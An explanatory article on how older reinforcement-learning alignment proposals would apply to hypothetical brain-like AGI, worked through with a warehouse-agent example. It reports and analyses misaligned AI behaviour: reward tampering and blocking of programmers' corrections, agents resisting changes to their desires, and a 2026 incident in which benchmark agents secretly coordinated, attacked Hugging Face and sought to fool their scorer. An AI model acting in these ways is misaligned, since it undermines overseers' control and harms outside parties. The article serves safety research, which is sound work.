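# Reinforcement-learning-era alignment proposals applied to brain-like AGI

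## How a brain-like agent learns, plans and is rewarded

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Between about 2010 and 2020, many of its concrete proposals assumed the system would be a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Researchers worked out how such an agent might learn what a person wants, how to penalize it for side effects and how to stop it safely. Researchers then turned to language models, which learn first by imitating text, and most of these proposals fell out of use.

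Reinforcement-learning-era alignment proposals would matter again if advanced AI turned out to resemble the brain. Brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a hypothetical general AI that learns and plans by principles similar to the human brain's. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of fifteen essays that AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes was still revising in 2026, argues that the brain runs a kind of reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented as software. The source code of a program with the same design would include a reward function, which scores what is happening now and so drives learning. Programmers could write any reward function they liked, but Byrnes considers it an open problem which one would make the agent care whether people live or die.

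### Reinforcement learning in a warehouse

Suppose an agent runs a warehouse. It directs the robots that fetch and pack goods, orders stock, and exchanges messages with suppliers and staff. A human supervisor has a stop button that halts both the robots and the agent. The programmers' first attempt at a reward function gives +1 for every parcel that a scanner at the loading door records as leaving on time, and −5 for every item that a sensor records as broken.

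The *state* is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: where the robots are, what is on the shelves, which orders are waiting. An *action* is anything the agent can do about it, and a *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions in each state. After every step the reward function issues a number, the *reward*. The agent's objective is the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less:

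G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ is the reward on the step after that, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If a step lasts an hour and γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes ten hours after r₁ counts for about 3.5. If γ is 0.99, it counts for about 9, so a small change in γ can affect whether the agent has reason to prepare for the next day.

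The *value function* gives, for each state, the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. Nobody can look this up, so the agent has to learn an estimate, and the part that does so is the *critic*. A standard method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate V after every step:

V(old state) ← V(old state) + α × [r + γV(new state) − V(old state)]

Say the critic valued the warehouse at 20 an hour ago, the agent has since earned 3, and the critic values the new situation at 25. With γ at 0.9, the old situation was worth 3 + 0.9 × 25 = 25.5, so the estimate was 5.5 too low. A learning rate α of 0.1 moves the estimate a tenth of the way, to 20.55. The quantity in square brackets is the reward prediction error. The responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel this error, as a neuroscientist recounts in an essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk.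 This parallel is one reason to look for reinforcement learning in the brain.

### What a world model and a planner add

An agent with only a policy and a critic has to make a mistake to learn from it. A *world model*, which is a learned model of how the world works, lets the agent learn from some mistakes by imagining them. The agent builds this model mostly by predicting its next sensory inputs, and the model's entries are unlabeled. The model covers people and the agent itself, so the warehouse agent's model will in time include the supervisor, the stop button, and how pressing the button affects the parcel count.

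A *planner* uses the model to compare courses of action before acting. Suppose the agent looks two hours ahead. The model predicts that sending every robot to the open orders would earn 6 in the first hour and 2 in the second, and leave the warehouse in a state that the critic values at 20. The plan's score is 6 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 20 = 24. Restocking the front shelves first would earn nothing in the first hour and 5 in the second, but leave a state worth 30, for a score of 28.8. The agent restocks, even though that plan earns less reward over the two hours.

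Every number in that comparison is a learned estimate. The reward function scores what is happening, and a plan hasn't happened yet, so the critic does most of the evaluation while the agent deliberates. The reward function affects that evaluation through how it has trained the critic so far. Much of what goes right or wrong with the older safety proposals depends on this arrangement.

Researchers call this combination model-based reinforcement learning. They also call it "actor-critic" when one part proposes actions and another rates them. Byrnes uses the terms loosely enough to include a child who touches a hot stove, learns that it was bad, and then uses a model of the kitchen to avoid doing it again. AI systems of this kind already work on narrow tasks. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes writes that the safety profile of brain-like AGI has more in common with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing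 program, than with language models, though it matches neither exactly.

### One decision cycle in Byrnes's account

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, more than 90 percent of the brain by volume, includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It learns from scratch, so its outputs are random and useless early in life and become useful with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. It holds the innate drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and it sends the training signals to the Learning Subsystem. On this view, squirrels and humans have broadly similar learning machinery, but squirrels end up burying nuts and humans end up seeking status because their Steering Subsystems train it differently.

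A cycle begins when the cortex produces a thought, which Byrnes defines broadly enough to include a memory, a plan or a command to stand up. Current sensory input and the world model limit which thoughts are possible, and past reinforcement influences which of them comes up. In the warehouse, a pallet has fallen across aisle 4, and the thought is "send the robots round through aisle 7".

A large set of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, then takes the thought as input and forecasts what the steering part is about to do. In an animal, one predictor forecasts salivation and another goosebumps. The critic is the predictor that forecasts *valence*, the overall verdict of good or bad. Together the forecasts make up a scorecard, a fixed list of numbers that the steering part can use. It needs the scorecard because it is fixed code with no access to concepts the cortex invented during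 life, such as debt or soy sauce.

The steering part then sets the actual valence. It can defer to the critic by using the critic's guess, or override the guess with its own value. Pain forces an override, and other entries on the scorecard can cause one too. For example, when an animal badly short of salt has a thought that predicts a salty taste, the steering part can assign the thought a positive valence even though the critic's guess, based on past experience, is negative. Byrnes suspects that real brains blend the two modes. For a long-range plan, the critic's guess mostly stands because there is no taste or injury yet to go on.

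If the verdict is positive, the thought persists, calls up further thoughts and starts to control behavior. If it is negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another. The agent therefore often weighs options one after the other. It thinks of aisle 7, then of asking the supervisor to have the pallet moved, and the thought with the higher valence persists. Rats at a fork in a maze seem to do something similar, since recordings from the hippocampus show them imagining one route and then the other.

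The last stage is learning. The robots take aisle 7, parcels reach the door or fail to, and the reward function scores the result. Any gap between forecast and outcome is used to correct the predictors. Byrnes illustrates this with a first bite of *prinsesstårta*, a Swedish cream cake. The predictors forecast something mildly pleasant, but the cake was far better, so the correction attached high value to the concept of eating it. From then on, any thought that activates the concept is attractive, and a workable plan to get some cake is more attractive than idle musing because plans more often lead to cake. A simple reaction to taste has become a goal, which the person may pursue by dropping hints to relatives before a birthday.

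In textbook reinforcement learning, reward depends only on states and actions, but according to Byrnes, reward in the brain also depends on what the animal is thinking, and this difference matters for safety.

### What programmers write and what the agent learns

| Part | Job | Counterpart in the brain | Where its content comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what will happen | Cortex | Learning from scratch, mainly by predicting sensory input |
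| Planner | Proposes thoughts and plans | Cortex | Learning from scratch, guided by valence |
| Critic and other predictors | Rate each thought | Mainly the striatum and related areas | Learning from scratch, from the steering part's corrections |
| Reward function | Scores what is happening | Hypothalamus and brainstem | Programmers, in place of evolution |

Programmers also write the learning algorithms and the overall architecture, and they may let an automated search tune settings such as learning rates or the relative strength of different drives. They do not write the concepts in the world model, which is still empty when they write the reward function and has no variable that stands for "supervisor" or "customer". Their code can refer to the scanner, the breakage sensor, a button press, or the output of a separate classifier they have trained, but not directly to the supervisor's wishes.

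Programmers can't simply leave the reward function empty. Byrnes points out in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that if MuZero's reward function always returned zero, it would produce random outputs forever and never start to pursue justice. Some parts of the reward function may be needed only to make the agent competent. Byrnes expects a young agent to need a curiosity drive, because it does not yet know that information is useful, and thinks that programmers could probably switch the drive off later. Programmers have to choose the rest of the reward function, with little research to draw on. Byrnes complains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that nearly all the effort in reinforcement learning and related parts of neuroscience goes into how rewards update the learned parts, and almost none into the reward function itself.

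Each of the two steps between what the designer wants and what the agent tries to do can fail. *Specification gaming* is earning reward in a way the designer did not intend, as when the warehouse agent sends empty boxes past the scanner. In *goal misgeneralization*, the critic stops matching the reward function in new situations, as when an agent that has learned to value full trucks keeps filling them after customers have switched to collecting their own orders. In *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth essay of the series, Byrnes expects both to cause severe trouble by default, but doubts that they are separate problems with separate solutions. Better tools for reading a network's internals, for example, would help with both.

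### How this differs from a language model

Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection. They then fine-tune it, partly with reinforcement learning, toward helpful answers and correct solutions. The weights usually stay fixed while people use the model, so what it picks up during a conversation stays in its temporary activity.

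A brain-like agent has no such boundary. When it reconciles two contradictory findings, it uses the same algorithm in the same way, whether it is in the laboratory or in its third year on the job. Byrnes considers this continual learning essential for capability but bad for safety. Testing the warehouse agent in January gives only weak evidence about how it will behave in July, just as a new president who means to stay honest can't reliably bind the person they will be in six months. The contrast with language models can be exaggerated, since people also have a short-term working memory that somewhat resembles a model's temporary activity, though a person with only that kind of memory would have amnesia.

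The other difference is where competence comes from. Pretraining turns observation directly into behavior, so a model that learns that the next letter is "a" also learns to write "a". Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that nothing in a brain works like that. Someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns a fact about the man and about queues, but joins only if they want ice cream or want to fit in. Likewise, a warehouse agent that watches the staff lock the chemical store every evening learns that people lock it. Whether the agent ever locks it depends on its rewards and its plans.

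As a rule of thumb, Byrnes attributes 99 percent of a language model's competent behavior to imitating people. He supports the figure with invented but plausible numbers for a hard mathematical proof. The chance of a correct answer might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after training on human or AI feedback, and 30 percent after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in this improvement. This count favors his conclusion, since the factor of 300 gained after pretraining makes the model useful to a mathematician. Byrnes says the rule of thumb could fail if developers scale up reinforcement learning far enough, and that worries about deception in language models should then grow correspondingly.

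### A hypothesis without an implementation

Nobody has published an algorithm for brain-like AGI. Byrnes wrote in his announcement of the finished series that such an algorithm would differ from any known one but share its safety-relevant features with actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. He puts the probability that AI will eventually be brain-like enough for his analysis to apply at well over one half. He guesses that a superintelligent version is 5 to 25 years away, though he is unsure about both ends of that range. Few of his colleagues plan on this basis. He estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that probably more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence.

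The neuroscience is contested too. Byrnes reports that connectionist modelers such as Randall O'Reilly would probably accept most of the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, while evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution built specialized modules into the cortex, would reject it. The sympathetic essay in Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details" but lists findings that fit it. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where a theory of hardwired steering would predict complexity. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartments of a learning center, which suggests many separate training signals rather than the single one a textbook agent has. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons signal whether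 a note came closer to the tutor's song, and these error signals drop off when the bird sings to a mate. These findings support the broad division of the brain into a part that learns and an innate part that trains it, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the predictors work as Byrnes describes.

Architecture matters more than anatomy for judging the older safety proposals. When asked what makes an algorithm brain-like for his purposes, Byrnes said the biggest single thing is probably whether it is actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. An engineer could arrive at that design without studying neuroscience, and would face the same problem of specifying a reward function.

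## Why language models displaced these proposals and what could bring them back

Most of the older proposals appeared between 2010 and about 2019. Stuart Armstrong described utility indifference in 2010 as a way to make an agent indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take whatever action their overseer would rate highest. Quantilizers, safe interruptibility and assistance games followed in 2016. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers sample from the good actions instead of taking the best one. Safe interruptibility, from Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, keeps interruptions from distorting what an agent learns. In the assistance games of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent serves a goal that only the human knows. In 2017 Armstrong proposed counterfactual oracles, which earn a score only when nobody reads their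 answers. Researchers published several impact penalties between 2017 and 2019 and developed myopic objectives as a safety measure around 2019.

The most impressive AI systems of those years were game players such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and safety researchers pictured advanced AI as a similar agent that starts out ignorant, explores, and maximizes a reward. Someone had to write that reward by hand or infer it from what people do. One plan was to collect a huge record of human behavior, compute the reward function that best explained it, and train an agent to maximize the result. Researchers knew this was naive, and assistance games were partly an attempt to fix it. Approval direction and quantilization were attempts to avoid maximization, but their inventors still assumed that developers would otherwise build a maximizer.

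### What language models changed

An agent that starts with no knowledge can't understand a warehouse supervisor's instruction to clear aisle 4 by noon until it learns what tends to follow those words. A pretrained language model has already learned from many texts in which people clear things, miss deadlines and complain about botched jobs. Even before any reward training, it can predict that the supervisor doesn't want the stock thrown away. Fine-tuning then mostly has to bring out helpful behavior that the model can already produce.

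The standard way to train language models on human preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), dates from the reinforcement learning era. Christiano and colleagues published an early version in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games, and by 2022 developers were applying it to language models. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to give answers that network scores highly. In a variant, an AI model does the comparing, guided by a written list of principles. RLHF is cruder than an assistance game, since no human acts alongside the model and the model keeps no explicit estimate of its uncertainty about what people want. But RLHF worked on large models, while researchers could solve assistance games exactly only in toy problems.

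In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) describe how reinforcement learning agents mastered Go, StarCraft II and data center cooling but never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. Human data made it possible to work on such problems, and RLHF let developers skip much of the older machinery. Human raters replaced a learned value function, knowledge from text reduced the need to explore, and reasoning in human terms reduced the need for a world model. Several safety proposals were designed for that older machinery. Safe interruptibility, for example, concerns how interruptions affect the values an agent learns from experience, so it has little relevance to a chatbot that answers a question and stops.

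None of this solved the older problems. Someone who asks a coding model to remove memory leaks from a file can usually count on it not to delete all the code, even though that would literally satisfy the request. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes largely accepts this but attributes it to imitation. He argues that when an AI instead searches for whatever meets a specification, there is no principled difference between a clever new solution and a loophole nobody had closed, so a search good enough to find such solutions will also find the loopholes.

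### Arguments for a return to explicit reward

Silver and Sutton think that training AI to imitate people and please raters limits how capable it can become. An expert who judges a cake recipe before anyone bakes it can reward only what experts already recognize as good, whereas someone who has eaten the cake can report how it turned out. They call a signal based on actual results a grounded reward, and suggest that heart rates, exam results, profits and carbon dioxide levels could all be used this way. Their example of what such rewards make possible is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for formal mathematics. It started from about a hundred thousand human proofs, generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

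The agent Silver and Sutton have in mind would learn for years from one continuous stream of experience, plan with a world model, and pursue a reward that a neural network computes from grounded signals. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step count, and adjust the mixture over time using the user's reported satisfaction. This design brings back an explicit reward function and the difficulty of choosing one. Silver and Sutton suggest that people could correct a bad reward by trial and error. Signs of human concern would prompt a change to the reward before a paperclip-making agent used up the Earth's resources. That works only for mistakes that people notice in time and can still reverse. A capable planner would also have a reason to get users to report satisfaction whether or not they got fitter. Silver and Sutton say that perfect alignment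 is not guaranteed and that long-running autonomous agents give people fewer chances to intervene.

Byrnes's case rests on what people can do and language models can't. His test is to write a business plan, found a company and grow it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue, with no human help. He also points out that a person can learn to drive in about a week, while self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. The driving comparison is weaker because, as commenters on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* objected, learner drivers bring years of everyday experience, and engineers have spent a century fitting roads and signs to human abilities.

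Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is less enthusiastic about trial-and-error learning but proposes a similar architecture. His system would learn a world model and use it to find plans that keep a built-in cost low. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so programmers would still have to specify it. The Asterisk essay describes substantial overlap between this proposal and Byrnes's view of the brain.

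### Where the new laboratories stand

Investors have put more than $2 billion into two companies pursuing these ideas. One is Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup that Silver left DeepMind to lead. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever in Europe according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. The UK fund Sovereign AI (2026) announced its backing the same month. In June the company named Google Cloud as its infrastructure partner (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*), and by September it had hired six senior people, four of them Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe its design as "No pre-training. No imitation." If the company keeps to that, its agents will start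 without the understanding of people that made language models manageable.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now leads AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion to build world models (Tech Times, 2026, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*). He considers language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He also told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), so the head of one of the best-funded programs doesn't share the worry that prompted the safety proposals.

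Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have cofounded a third venture, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. On Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also calls catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose old skills as it acquires new ones, "totally curable". Most of this information comes from founders and their backers. It shows that capable people are trying to build such agents, but it is poor evidence that they will succeed.

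### How far language models have come

Meanwhile, language models keep passing tests that looked too hard for them. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments with no instructions, which is close to what skeptics mean by figuring things out. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

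Part of Silver and Sutton's argument is now out of date in mathematics. They gave new theorems as an example of what existing human data can't capture. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 that was found with the company's model Claude.

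Figures from inside OpenAI are more mixed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimates that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46 percent without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models. Doubling in seven months is fast, although staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. A few hours' work is still very far from running a company for years, so these figures can't settle Byrnes's argument.

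Many AI researchers expect that large enough language models won't need continual learning or a separate world model. If they are right, Asterisk concedes, Byrnes's theory has little bearing on AI safety. Other researchers keep both possibilities open. The Google DeepMind essay *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists both scaling models and data and shifting to a new technological paradigm among the routes from AGI to superintelligence.

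### A full return or a partial one

If the paradigm changed completely, developers would drop imitation and build something like Ineffable's superlearner, with a reward function and continual learning from the start. The older proposals would then apply to roughly the kind of system their inventors had in mind.

In a partial return, developers would keep the pretrained language model but get most of its competence from reward. They have already moved in this direction. Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, which describes giving its model the right incentives instead of teaching it how to solve a problem. Silver and Sutton also note that coding models increasingly learn by running code and observing what happens. The Riemann proof and the ARC-AGI-3 scores weaken the case for a full return but are compatible with a partial one, because models like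 the ones behind these results owe some of their ability to reward, though outsiders can't tell how much.

A partial return to reinforcement learning would revive some of the old problems, but few of the old solutions would apply. The model would still start with human concepts, but its training could lead to specification gaming. It might also lack the separate critic or planner that several of the proposals require a programmer to modify. Byrnes holds that the imitation that makes a language model follow instructions in a common-sense way also keeps it from going far beyond what people have already worked out. If so, developers who use reward to push past that limit give up some of the safety that imitation provides.

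### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to use one specified software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited that way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared software repository. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used this message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked, more than to steal answer keys.

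Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, so they hardly needed answer keys. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way, and they looked for details of this check in order to fool it. OpenAI had implemented no such check, and an agent that submitted its computed flag would have passed. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour of recruitment. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer's code, information about the scorer or access to it, and this was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. An AI model classified the agents' motives, METR had no time to check the results closely, and the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

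The agents understood what OpenAI wanted. Their reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task, but this very rarely made them hold back. One agent justified continuing by reasoning that its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Language models' great advantage over earlier agents is that they know what people mean, but that knowledge did little to restrain these agents.

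The incident is weaker evidence that the agents valued reward for its own sake. They were told that any approach other than using the specified flaw would fail, so an agent that only wanted to complete its assignment would also have had reason to study the scorer. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. That would be odd for an agent that cared only about its own score, though several of them believed they had already lost any chance to pass. METR did not investigate how training produced the behavior, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it trained the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents.

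These language models were also being tested, and testing does not normally change a model's weights. A brain-like agent would learn from any trick that raised its reward, and could then favor such tricks in its next task.

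## Four checks before reusing a proposal built for reinforcement learning

Most of the older proposals took the form of mathematics about an agent with a utility function, or of a description of how a well-behaved agent would decide. To use one in a brain-like agent, programmers have to write code that acts on a particular part of the agent and keeps working as the agent learns. Four questions help to show whether they can:

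1. Where does the proposal go in the code?
2. Can the code find the things the proposal refers to?
3. Does the critic inherit the property the programmers wanted?
4. Does the proposal survive an agent that foresees it?

Suppose the warehouse programmers want their agent never to hide a breakage from the supervisor, and they want the supervisor to stay in control of the warehouse.

### Where does the proposal go in the code?

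A textbook agent has one utility function that both defines success and ranks its options. A brain-like agent splits these two jobs between the reward function and the critic. An instruction such as "subtract a penalty from the agent's utility" is therefore incomplete until the programmers decide which of the two gets the penalty. They could also put the safeguard in the planner, or in the output channel that carries the agent's messages and commands to the outside world.

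| Place | What the programmers might add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | A deduction of 50 when an audit finds a hidden breakage | It comes after the event, and changes plans only as the critic learns from it |
| Critic | A very low value, set by hand, for the concept of hiding a breakage | Later learning can overwrite it |
| Planner | A rule that rejects any plan involving a hidden breakage | The code has to recognize hiding in the agent's own predictions |
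| Output channel | A filter that compares outgoing reports with the breakage sensor | The agent still wants what it wanted before, and has a reason to get around the filter |

Experience can quickly overwrite a value that the programmers set. Suppose they set the value of hiding a breakage to −50, but the agent's experience keeps indicating a value of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each correction removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after 22 corrections the value is only about −5. A deduction in the reward function lasts as long as the code does, but a penalty the next morning does little good if the agent has already copied itself to an outside server or edited its own reward function.

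Replying to a reader who had recommended the corrigibility transformation, a way of rewriting a goal so that the agent accepts shutdown, Byrnes distinguished designing a reward function from designing a motivation. A reward function is executable code, whereas people usually describe a motivation in words, such as "the agent wants to tell the supervisor the truth". Some proposals express the motivation in mathematics, but they tend to leave out how to identify which learned variables stand for a person, a shutdown switch or a person's wishes. Even perfect code for a motivation might not work as a reward function, because the critic could still learn something else from it. Programmers who had such code might do better to remove the reinforcement learning and put the code directly into the planner.

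### Can the code find what the proposal refers to?

The stop button is the easy case, because the programmers can wire it up so that the code reads its signal. But the signal shows only whether someone has pressed the button. If a robot parks a pallet in front of it, the signal stays at zero and the code can't detect that the button is blocked.

People are harder to find in an agent's world model. Byrnes imagines a robot watching someone soak lentils. Something like "Pattern 957823" becomes active in its world model along with many other patterns, and no label marks any of them as a person's deliberate action. Programmers can partly avoid the problem by giving the person a dedicated channel. If the supervisor types instructions at a terminal, the code can treat every keystroke as a deliberate human act, and a network can learn to predict what the supervisor would type next. But the programmers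 care about what the supervisor wants, and the code needs the unlabeled concepts to infer that from keystrokes. Someone else, or the agent itself, could also take over the terminal.

"The supervisor stays in control" is harder still, because it describes a course of events. Suppose the agent locks the supervisor out on Monday, reorganizes the warehouse, and hands back control on Friday. A function that evaluates only the state of the warehouse on Saturday would miss the lockout, because the supervisor is back in charge by then. In 2021 Byrnes sketched an agent that would rate every plan on how well it matched the desired outcome and how well it matched the idea that the humans remain in control, then combine the two ratings. That would rule out the Monday lockout, provided the code can recognize the idea in a plan.

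One way to find such an idea is to train a classifier. People could watch warehouse footage and mark, second by second, when the supervisor is in control. The classifier would learn which activity in the world model goes with those labels, and the programmers could then use its output in the reward function. Byrnes once described this method for the concept of human flourishing, with YouTube videos as the footage. He called it lousy but thought that with much more work it had a better than zero chance of success. Researchers could also search the network directly with interpretability tools, which analyze what its internal activity represents.

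Either method has a better chance if the agent's concepts resemble human ones. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects many of them to match, because useful concepts summarize information that the world repeats in many places. For example, light readings from all over a town rise and fall together, so a system that predicts them well will have some variable for daytime. If being in control is such a concept, the programmers are looking for something definite. Byrnes is more doubtful, because an agent judging a new technology has to think about a world that already contains it, and the natural concepts of that world may differ from today's.

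A brain-like agent never stops learning, so finding the concept once is not enough. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a minimal example. One predictive model might encode 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as the pair (0.9, 0.1), while another encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If a reward function reads the pair directly, it starts to reward the opposite behavior when the agent switches models, although nothing in the world has changed. Similarly, code that could once pick out "the supervisor is in control" in a brain-like agent may read something else after months of further learning.

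### Does the critic inherit the property?

Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. In Byrnes's account, their reward function would score the drug highly, but their critic rates the plan of taking it as bad, and plans depend on the critic. Since they never take the drug, the reward function never corrects the critic. Some people in effect edit their reward function to agree with the critic, as when a person with alcoholism takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

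This is goal misgeneralization, though to the person it looks like good sense. To whoever wrote the reward function, it would look like an agent that avoids its training signal and then tampers with the code. Similarly, a warehouse agent that has come to value full trucks might find reasons to put off a trial of customer collection, because it foresees that the trial would change what it values. Byrnes's essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. It helps the programmers if they like the values the agent is protecting and hurts them otherwise. Byrnes considers it a very strong default, though not inevitable, that an agent with long-term aims will resist changes to its desires. People, for example, often welcome the way their desires change with age.

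#### Planning with today's reward function

If the agent can alter its reward function, an ordinary planner has a reason to do so. Everitt and colleagues analyze a remedy that Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, called current-reward-function optimization. Let S stand for the state at each step and Θ for the settings of the reward function, and let k be the present step. An ordinary agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of

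R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

The modified agent judges every future state by the settings in force now:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Suppose the warehouse agent could either ship 80 parcels today, or spend part of the day editing the file to raise the reward per parcel from 1 to 100 and ship 70. The ordinary agent edits the file because it counts those 70 parcels at the new reward, for a total of 7,000. The modified agent counts them at the current reward, for a total of 70, so it ships the 80 parcels instead.

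The programmers also want to be able to change the reward function themselves. Suppose they are about to install a new version that favors careful packing, under which the agent would ship only 60 parcels today instead of 80. If the modified agent considers how the update would change its behavior, its current function gives 60 for accepting the update and 80 for blocking it, so the agent blocks it. The programmers can avoid this by having the agent plan as if it would keep following the current function even after an update. It then expects to ship 80 parcels either way and gains nothing by interfering.

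Everitt and colleagues work through both versions in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The programmers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favors rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent walks past. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. An optimal ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that plans with its current reward function and anticipates how changes to it would affect its later behavior avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans the same way but ignores that effect neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

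So the second version protects the programmers' ability to make corrections, while the first protects the reward function against accidents. Both results depend on assumptions that a real warehouse could violate. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If suppliers could inspect the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The analysis also doesn't show how to write a good reward function.

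A brain-like agent poses a further difficulty because the formula requires the planner to apply the reward function itself to imagined futures. The warehouse reward function takes scanner and sensor readings, but an agent thinking about next month's suppliers doesn't imagine those readings, so it consults the critic instead. The guarantee therefore carries over only as far as the critic matches the current reward function, and Everitt and colleagues don't analyze what a trained system actually learns to pursue. The formula also changes planning but not learning. If a technician accidentally sets the parcel reward to 100 for an hour, the critic learns from the inflated numbers, and whatever the agent was doing in that hour will look attractive to it afterwards.

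#### Reshaping the critic or freezing it

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* treats the agent as running two learning processes, one that updates beliefs and one that uses reward to update desires. The longer the second process runs, the better the agent's desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, and it leads to specification gaming. An obvious remedy is to stop updating desires at some point and keep updating beliefs.

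Machine learning engineers use a similar trick, early stopping, to prevent a network from memorizing noise. It works because networks tend to learn the simple, genuine pattern first. Byrnes doubts that an agent learns desires in that order. "Don't mislead the supervisor" is no simpler than "don't get caught misleading the supervisor", since both require a model of what the supervisor believes. He expects an agent to learn the second desire first because getting caught immediately affects how people react, so stopping early would preserve the wrong desire.

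A more selective method is to find a good concept in the world model, give it a very high value by hand, and limit all later updates so that no other desire can compete. Byrnes proposed a version of this in 2023 and has since become more pessimistic about it. The concept keeps changing as the agent learns, and the agent may meet cases that fit one part of it and clash with another. Suppose the company replaces the warehouse supervisor with a committee that approves whatever a scheduling program suggests. It would be unclear whether anyone was still in control. A person would consider the case from several angles and notice how each one felt. An agent with a frozen critic has no such reactions to consult, so what it does next depends on details of the code. This problem, under-sculpting, also makes the agent harder to predict, because its final desires depend on which ones it happened to have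 when the updates stopped.

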